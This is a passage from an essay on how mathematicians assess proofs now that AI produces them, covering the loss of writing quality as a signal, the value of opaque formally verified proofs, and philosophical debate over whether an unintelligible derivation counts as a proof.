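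The Harvard number theorist Benedict Gross added that Gerd Faltings had convinced the specialists in his audience with a lecture soon after announcing his proof of the Mordell conjecture. Gross thought one or two clear lectures by Mochizuki should be enough too. In *the abc conjecture has not been proved*, mathbabe (2012) had already made a similar argument, pointing out that Wiles lectured on his proof and Perelman answered experts' questions.

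Specialists can interrupt a lecture with questions, so a successful lecture is good evidence that a proof is correct. Failure is weaker evidence against a proof, since some listeners wrongly thought Freedman's ideas were crazy. Alpöge could not have lectured successfully on his proof in November, but he did not need to, because the Lean proof was much stronger evidence than any lecture. For a proof without a machine check, early results and clear explanations are still among the best available signs that it is correct.

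### When good prose stopped being evidence

Aaronson thought the TeX test alone caught at least 60% of wrong breakthroughs. If we suppose that 2% of correct ones also lacked TeX, then lacking it divided a paper's odds of being correct by 30, while using it multiplied them by about 2.5. The 2% is invented, although Aaronson named two physicists who had made real breakthroughs without TeX. Today any AI model can typeset a paper perfectly, so wrong papers use TeX as well as right ones, and the test no longer separates them.

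Good writing is also no longer a reliable sign of good mathematics. Tao told Live Science that terrible mathematicians used to be terrible writers too, and would emphasise the wrong things, but that "AI has broken that signal".

The quality of a paper's writing was never much help in spotting professionals' mistakes. Granville (2023), in *Accepted proofs*, observes that most papers with important mistakes are coherent and grammatical. Writing quality mainly helped editors and busy experts filter out amateurs. AI lets an amateur's paper look like a professional's, so readers have to examine the mathematics much more often before rejecting a paper.

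The signs can now also mislead in the other direction. AI proofs dwell on routine material and cite earlier work badly, both of which were on Aaronson's list. He later added an eleventh sign, that a paper never discusses the barriers that stopped earlier attempts, and Moshkovitz complained of almost exactly this in OpenAI's paper on the Unique Games Conjecture. An expert in 2008 could reasonably have put aside a paper with these faults after ten minutes, but in 2026 they may mean only that a model wrote it.

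A well-written paper was also evidence that somebody knowledgeable had thought the subject worth months of work. In *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (Daily Nous, 2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that when an expert human writes a philosophical text, this is itself evidence that the view deserves attention. Philosophers may have little other evidence, whereas a mathematician who receives an AI proof can at least ask for a Lean version and a short statement to check.

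### An important theorem and an important proof

The quick opinions that journals ask for are mostly about whether a theorem would be important if it were true, meaning that people could use it or have good reason to want the answer. The importance of its proof is a separate question, which depends on whether the proof's ideas explain the theorem or can be used elsewhere.

The generalised Riemann hypothesis shows how useful a bare statement can be. In 1976 the computer scientist Gary Miller designed a test for whether a number *n* is prime, based on trying a simple calculation with a series of small numbers. If the hypothesis is true, it is enough to try the numbers up to 2(ln *n*)², as Eric Bach later showed. For *n* near 10¹⁰⁰ that means about 106,000 trials. Alpöge's Lean code proves the generalised hypothesis as well as Riemann's original one, so it removed the "if". Someone who uses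 the test does not need to know anything about theta lifts. (The 2002 method for primes had never needed the hypothesis.)

Paulson (2023), in *When is a computer proof a proof?*, gives an example of an important result whose proof explained very little. A projective plane of order *n* has *n*² + *n* + 1 points and as many lines, with *n* + 1 points on each line and exactly one line through any two points. A plane of order 2 has seven points, with three on each line, and is easy to draw. A plane of order 10 would have 111 points and 111 lines, which one can record in a grid of 12,321 zeros and ones. In 1989 a huge computer search showed that no such plane exists. Paulson says the result has major implications for combinatorics, although it has no surveyable proof.

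A failed proof can be more valuable than many correct ones. Weatherall and Wolfson's best example is *Analysis Situs*, the 1895 paper in which Poincaré set out to found algebraic topology. It contained so many errors that he wrote five supplements. He wrongly claimed that any three-dimensional space with the same homology as a sphere (roughly, the same number of holes) must be a sphere. He then found a counterexample made from a dodecahedron and replaced the claim with the conjecture that Perelman later proved. Kempe's proof was also wrong, but mathematicians still use his colour swaps.

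Weatherall and Wolfson use such cases to argue that correctness, by which they mean that someone could formalise the proof, is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to have "epistemic value". A proof has this value if it does what mathematicians want proofs to do. Correctness isn't sufficient because the theorem may interest no one, or the proof may not help anyone understand the subject. They cite Yehuda Rav's thought experiment about an oracle that can say whether any mathematical statement is true. Rav thought such an oracle would be a disaster for mathematics, because people invent methods and concepts while looking for proofs.

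Their argument that correctness isn't necessary is weaker. They concede that mathematicians ultimately need correct arguments to justify a theorem, and that Poincaré's errors were valuable because they helped people find such arguments. The example shows only that a wrong proof can contain important ideas.

They also say that a proof no human can understand contributes nothing to what mathematicians are doing. But they acknowledge in the same passage that just knowing a theorem is true can help in proving others. The search for a plane of order 10 and the four-colour proof both contributed in this way. Their claim would be more convincing if it were limited to the proof's contribution to understanding. A verified but opaque proof of an important theorem has great value because it establishes that the theorem is true, however little it explains.

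### Does an opaque proof contain deeper ideas?

The difficulty of following a proof doesn't show how profound it is. Some of the deepest proofs are very easy to follow, such as Georg Cantor's 1891 proof that no list can contain every infinite decimal. Given any list, we can construct a decimal whose first digit differs from the first digit of the first entry, whose second digit differs from the second digit of the second entry, and so on. (We avoid the digits 0 and 9 because 0.4999… and 0.5 are the same number.) The new decimal differs from every entry. A teenager can follow this in a few minutes, and logicians have used the idea ever since. In contrast, the search for a plane of order 10 was unreadable because it had so many cases.

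Novelty doesn't fully explain the proof's difficulty either. In March 2026 Tao said that a problem like the Riemann hypothesis would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had connected before. Zador writes that mathematicians have so far found no new type of mathematics in the proof. Tao's second suggestion may have been closer, since the proof seems to join an unusual number of fields, and much of the difficulty may come from having to know them all.

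Some of the opacity came from unfinished writing. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge's written version had about 60,000 pages, and that Alpöge expected most of it to be unnecessary. The style that Li and colleagues found in AI proofs may also make them harder to follow, but a good editor can change it, at least if the underlying argument is familiar.

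The best way to find out why a proof is hard to follow is to rewrite it more clearly. If specialists can then follow it at once, the problem was the writing. If they still have to learn a new object, such as the strange code in the Unique Games proof, the proof contains something new to them. Whether it is also deep depends on what they can do with it afterwards, which nobody can judge in the first few weeks.

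### Is an unintelligible derivation a proof?

De Toffoli and Duede think AI's success should change what mathematicians mean by an ideal proof. On their account, a proof gives people a reason to believe a theorem without relying on anyone's testimony, and mathematicians have been able to get such reasons from one another because ordinary proofs are intelligible and shareable. Ordinary proofs also have gaps, unstated assumptions and small mistakes, but they are usually said to work anyway because someone could in principle turn them into formal proofs, which makes formal proof the gold standard. De Toffoli and Duede reject this ideal because a derivation that nobody can understand gives no insight into why the theorem is true. They conclude that such a derivation falls short of a proof.

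Their description of what is missing is accurate, but their standard is hard to apply to human mathematics. They acknowledge that mathematicians trust results from areas they do not know, but mathematicians also take results in their own areas on trust. In a talk, the American mathematician Emily Riehl quotes Scholze as saying he was happy that many groups around the world were studying his theory, but that as far as he knew they had all stopped short of the difficult proof he later wanted a computer to check. Group theorists also relied on the classification for decades while its proof had gaps.

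De Toffoli and Duede can reply that someone could in principle have gone back and checked. But the same is true of Alpöge's code, since each line follows from earlier ones by stated rules and could be checked by hand. At a minute per line and 2,000 hours a year, the original 17 million lines would take about 140 years, and the compact version of 76,000 lines less than eight months. Some lines would probably take longer, but the calculation shows that being checkable in principle cannot distinguish human proofs from machine ones. The difference must be that people learn something from checking the human ones.

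In *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, Duede and Davey argue that a computer's output can give people a priori knowledge, which does not rest on observation or experiment. The AI may be opaque and the proof impossible for a human to survey, but a proof-checker must automate the way people check proofs. This is compatible with the later essay if one can know that a theorem is true without having what De Toffoli and Duede call a proof. In that case, their argument is no reason to doubt the Riemann hypothesis.

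Tanswell and Berg (2025) go further, arguing that a proof from a language model can never give properly mathematical justification, even after a computer or a person has checked it. This claim is hard to accept for short proofs. If a model wrote out Cantor's argument and a student followed every step, the student would have the same reason to believe the conclusion as if Cantor had written it.

Under other definitions, an AI proof can count as a proof even if nobody understands it. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, points out that David Hilbert defined a proof as what is now called a formal proof, and this definition does not mention readers. Nesterov adds that people happily use chess programs and image classifiers that nobody understands. The comparison is limited, because a chess program only needs to win, whereas many people read a proof to find out why something is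 true.

Aaronson says in *Death of proof greatly exaggerated* that when mathematicians call a theorem "proved", they mean they agree that all the ideas for a formal, machine-checkable proof are in place. With the Riemann hypothesis, they got the formal proof first and then had to look for the ideas. Earlier in 2026, Weatherall and Wolfson had written that mathematicians almost never settle a dispute by formalising the argument. That was a fair description of the past, but by November a formal proof was enough to settle the Riemann hypothesis.

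Tao's position is the most useful in practice. He says mathematicians should regard a proof nobody can properly explain as "incomplete", even if a computer has verified it. This leaves people free to believe and use the theorem, while making clear that work remains. He also says authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear expert-level talk on it. That rule is more doubtful, because if Alpöge had followed it, Rubinstein and Sernau would have had nothing to explain or shorten.

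The case for accepting such proofs now rests partly on the hope that understanding will come later. *AI is turning math into a science* (Cutts, 2026) says that mathematicians have been both telescope and astronomer, and that AI is separating the two roles. Astronomers often see something years before they can explain it. Paulson had rejected a similar comparison three years earlier because astronomers, unlike mathematicians, have always had to live with errors of observation. Independent checkers largely address his objection, which is about certainty, but they don't help mathematicians explain the result.

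The French mathematician David Bessis predicts that formal mathematics will split into two layers, the intelligible Mathlib and an unintelligible "Mathslop" of results that are known to be correct but that no human has understood. *The fall of the theorem economy*, a LessWrong discussion of his essay of the same name, quotes this prediction, and one reader replied that the unintelligibility might be only a passing stage. That is probably true for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because so many people want to understand it. Less famous results may remain unintelligible much longer. For example, mathematicians have known since 1989 that there is no projective plane of order 10, but they still cannot explain why without the computer search.
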